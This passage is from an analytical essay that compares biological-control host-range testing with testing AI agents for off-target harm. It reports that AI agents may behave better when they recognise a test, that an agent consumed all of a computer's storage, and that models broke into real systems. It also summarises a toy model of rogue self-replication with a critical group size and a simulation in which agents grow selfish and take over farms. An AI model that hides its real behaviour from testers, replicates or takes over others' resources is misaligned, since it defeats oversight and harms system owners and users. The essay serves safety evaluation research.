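This kind of search reduces the need for the premise. A biologist has to choose the test plants in advance, because the experiment can't show how an insect treats a plant that isn't in the cage. A tester with a full record of a run can look for harm to anything in the sandbox, whether or not it was on the test list. *OSWorld 2.0* included checks for side effects in some of its tasks, and in one case an AI agent used up all of a computer's storage to continue its task, risking a crash.

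Without an ordering, though, testers can't generalise as they can with Wapshere's method, which uses results from a few dozen plants to judge hundreds of others. Twenty runs without off-target effects in unrelated sandboxes give much less reason for confidence about a system that wasn't in any of them.

### Errors on the safe side

Cage tests usually overestimate the risk an insect poses, but an AI agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so passing is weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Harsher tests don't reliably solve this, because they may also be easier to recognise.

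Testers wouldn't have to err on the safe side if they knew how large their errors could be. If forecasts were never wrong by more than a factor of five, a forecast of 2 cases per 100,000 would mean a true rate of at most 10, and a developer could decide whether that was acceptable. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were usually close, but one was about 21 times too low. They also covered chat replies, not actions on live systems.

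Without a bias towards caution or a known margin of error, tests can still give good reason to restrict an AI agent or withhold it from release, but they give much weaker reason to declare it safe.

### The same thing before and after release

Insects of the same species differ from one another, but a developer can release an exact copy of the weights and harness it tested. In practice, developers and their customers keep changing models, prompts and tools. It would be enough for developers to know what had changed and repeat the tests that the change affected. A rule could prohibit untested changes, but it would be burdensome and stricter than necessary.

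An AI agent with a long-term memory is harder to keep constant. Notes it made last month can affect what it does today, even if nobody has changed the model or its tools. Developers could test copies that already hold months of notes, or clear the memory at intervals.

### A record of outcomes

Regulators need to know how often a programme's tests fail to decide how far to trust the next result, even though the programme can release a safe insect without knowing this. The record of test failures is incomplete even for weed control, and it is worse for AI agents, where developers took up to seven months to discover that their own models had broken into real systems.

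Yet AI developers could build a better record of off-target effects than biologists have. Biologists cannot take a random sample of encounters between weevils and plants and find out what happened in each, but a developer whose harness logs every action can have people check 3,000 random runs. If the checkers found no harm, the true rate of harmful runs would probably be below 0.1%. They would sometimes have to contact the owners of other systems, because a log shows what an agent did but not always the result. This approach fails for open-weight models, because the developer has no logs from copies that other people run.

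The five premises therefore support a more limited conclusion than a developer would want. Tests can reveal situations in which an AI agent does harm and estimate how often it does so in them, but finding no harm is weak evidence about untested situations.

### Many tasks and frequent releases

One objection to the comparison as a whole is that an AI agent's target changes from task to task. A flea beetle released against ragwort has the same target all its life, while an agent may book a flight in the morning and edit a database in the afternoon. The same action can therefore be on target in one task and off target in another. For example, an agent should add a suitcase to a shopping cart if the user asked for one, but not if the user asked only for a flight.

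An AI agent's target varies with its task, which is a good reason to distrust any certificate that an agent is safe in general. This is less of a problem for testing, because testers can define the target separately for each kind of task. Biologists similarly treat an insect as a new release when it is taken to another country or used against another weed. But the number of definitions grows quickly. Covering 50 kinds of task in ten environments would require 500.

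New models arrive every few months, too quickly for anyone to build up a long record of each. But AI developers could judge a test method by its record across many models, just as biologists learned their error rate by pooling results from hundreds of species. The pooled error rate would stop being useful if a new model were much better than its predecessors at recognising tests.

### AI agents that reason about their tests

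Weevils don't behave well in a cage in order to be released. If an AI model behaved well during testing for that reason, more trials would add little evidence of safety, because the same motive would affect every trial. In that case, 300 trials without an off-target effect would not show that the risk is below about 1%, as they otherwise would.

A model can adjust its behaviour for a test only if it can tell the test from real work. When OpenAI replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled the replays as evaluations about as often as the originals. That is encouraging for everyday tasks, but tests of rare, high-stakes situations are harder to disguise, so the comparison with insects does not hold for them.

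### Many copies at once

Most of the tests described so far put one AI agent in one sandbox. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) give a reason this may not be enough. They ask when a group of misaligned AI agents could grow without human help by breaking into computers and starting more agents there.

Let *N* be the number of AI agents. In each round, a fraction *μ* of them drop out, for instance because someone shuts them down. A successful break-in adds an average of *κ* new AI agents per existing one. If each AI agent works alone and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected change in a round is

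*N* × (*κq* − *μ*)

The group grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ* and shrinks if it is smaller, whatever its size.

If the AI agents cooperate, a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka give its chance of success as

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a tested group of size *N*₀, and *β* measures how much additional members help. The group breaks even when *p*(*N*) equals *μ*/*κ*, which happens at a critical size:

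*N*\* = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*)

In the worked example, a laboratory tests 16 AI agents that succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to maintain their numbers. The laboratory correctly finds that a group this size would shrink. With *β* at 0.035, however, a group of more than about 463 identical agents would grow. Ecologists call this pattern, in which a population grows only above a certain size, a strong Allee effect.

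The figure of 463 is very sensitive to *β* and is not a forecast. Doubling *β* would lower it to about 86, and halving *β* would raise it to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that any existing group is near the threshold. The model assumes that the AI agents never run short of computers to break into, and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one.

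Crawley and Tanaka do identify a gap in the evidence. OpenAI has run about 10,000 AI agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups on tasks related to cybersecurity cover at most 16 agents. They want developers to increase group size gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how the groups' abilities grow.

Reid and colleagues call this kind of uncontrolled copying "rogue replication". They warn that in an open environment nobody would have the authority to shut down the whole population. An organisation using AI agents can limit their number and spending, but it relies largely on the model's developer to tell it whether the model can replicate.

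A group can also change for the worse even when all its members start out well. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulated 100 farms, each run by an AI agent with a short list of written principles. Barley and hops farmers had to trade to make beer, then decide how much of it to give to humans and how much to invest in taking over other farms. After each round, the agents revised their principles and 40 farms changed hands. The agents that invested the most were the most likely to gain farms.

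Farms whose principles required them to give humans at least half their beer soon lost out to more selfish ones. Principles that required AI agents to refuse trade with selfish partners slowed the decline, but by rounds 80 to 100 only about 6% of the beer went to humans. The most successful principles relaxed these requirements when generosity became rare. Farms that started with these principles gave humans 33% of the beer over the whole simulation, compared with 22% and 27% for farms that started with two stricter versions.

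In this game, generosity slows a farm's growth, so some decline is unsurprising. AI agents today don't usually compete to take over one another's resources, and Chassang notes that those in the Hugging Face break-in spread ideas rather than full copies of themselves. The simulation still shows how a test of the original AI agents could be accurate but soon out of date.

Host-range tests have a similar weakness. Researchers test small numbers of insects and can't predict how numerous the insects will become. The damage to Oregon's roses came from an outbreak far larger than any cage could hold. So this objection doesn't invalidate the comparison, but biological control has no ready-made test for large groups of AI agents.

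### Published comparisons with ecology

Chassang also compares AI agents to bacteria. Bacteria can pass small rings of DNA, called plasmids, to one another, even across species, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. AI agents can similarly pass on useful tricks in files and messages. Antibiotic doses too weak to stop ordinary bacteria favour resistant ones, and Chassang argues that weak safeguards could likewise lead AI agents to learn how to get around them.

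If so, a badly isolated sandbox could make later AI agents more dangerous, but only if something learned in the test outlasts it. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so what the agent learned would have to remain in stored files or in records that a developer later used for training.

Chassang acknowledges that the comparison is limited because AI agents can plan ahead, and so also compares them to insurgents, who hide within a larger population. Chassang suggests training ordinary AI agents to recognise and report bad behaviour in others.

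In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone compare abandoned AI-controlled robots to Florida's Burmese pythons, which pet owners probably released into the Everglades. The pythons have devastated native mammals there. Stone and Stone propose rules modelled partly on those for exotic animals, including licences for makers and owners, tests before sale, tags on individual robots and bounties for capturing strays. They also suggest requiring parts that wear out, because a python eventually dies but a machine may last for decades.

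Their proposals concern physical robots, mainly what happens to them after their owners lose interest. An abandoned AI agent poses a similar problem, since it can keep running after everyone has forgotten about it. Passwords and permissions that expire could stop such an agent, much as parts that wear out would stop a robot.

Other researchers apply ecology to whole systems. *Agents in a Tangled Bank* argues that the law should regulate the ecosystem in which AI agents, people and institutions interact, as well as individual agents. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators need checking against recorded harm before anyone relies on them, just as biologists' rules for picking effective insects needed checking.

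### What an analogy can establish

Researchers have had a similar argument about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that the two technologies differ too much, partly because AI has many uses and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if the two things don't match closely. It can provide concepts, help people avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

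Hatz thinks we can learn even from the differences between two cases. Many of the works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. They conclude that a direct copy would work badly, partly because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

The comparison between organisms and AI agents can hardly fail if it counts as useful both when a match suggests a policy and when a mismatch provides a warning. A stricter standard is whether it leads to useful experiments that people might not otherwise have run. Biological control has at least suggested some candidates. For example, testers could block an agent's permitted route partway through a task, as biologists remove the target weed partway through a two-phase test.

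An analogy can't supply the results of those experiments. The four known false negatives in weed control can't be used to estimate how often tests of AI agents fail. Hatz also reports a concern that nuclear history is a single case. Biological control has more than 1,500 releases to learn from, but they provide evidence only about insects, mites and fungi.

### Staged release of modified mosquitoes

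Genetically modified mosquitoes, which scientists are developing to control malaria, may be a better model for some AI agents than weevils are. In some designs, released males carry a gene that kills their daughters before adulthood, so the modification dies out after releases stop. Other designs use a gene drive, a genetic change passed to more than the usual half of an insect's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population.

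Under World Health Organization guidance, researchers test modified mosquitoes in phases, starting in the laboratory, moving to small or confined field trials, and then making larger releases in steps, followed by monitoring. *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes a study that should help inform larger ones.

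Staged release provides evidence from the field early on, so it relies less on the idea that harm clusters near the target or that laboratory tests err towards caution. It suits hosted AI agents well, because a developer can begin with a few hundred users and narrow permissions, and withdraw the AI agent if something goes wrong. Evidence also accumulates quickly, since a popular AI agent could complete 30,000 tasks in a day, while a single generation of mosquitoes takes weeks. If that many independent tasks cause no harm, the true rate of harm is probably below 0.01%.

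The method depends on someone noticing harm, even more than host-range testing does. If a developer takes months to discover a break-in, a two-week trial will appear safe even if a break-in happens during it. Small trials can also miss effects that appear only in large groups. Crawley and Tanaka note that biologists have studied population thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited species, so that a few escaped mosquitoes would die out. A similar threshold for AI agents would make a small trial falsely reassuring.

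Another difficulty is consent. *Malaria control*, published by SciDev.Net in November 2026, asks who will control the risks and rules of gene drives as the research nears Africa. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Website owners usually have no say in whether an AI agent on trial visits their sites.

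Staged release also requires that a small release stays small. This is realistic for a hosted AI agent or for mosquitoes whose modification dies out, but much less so for a gene drive designed to spread or an open-weight model that anyone can download and copy on the first day. In the last two cases, as with the release of a weevil, most of the evidence has to come before release.
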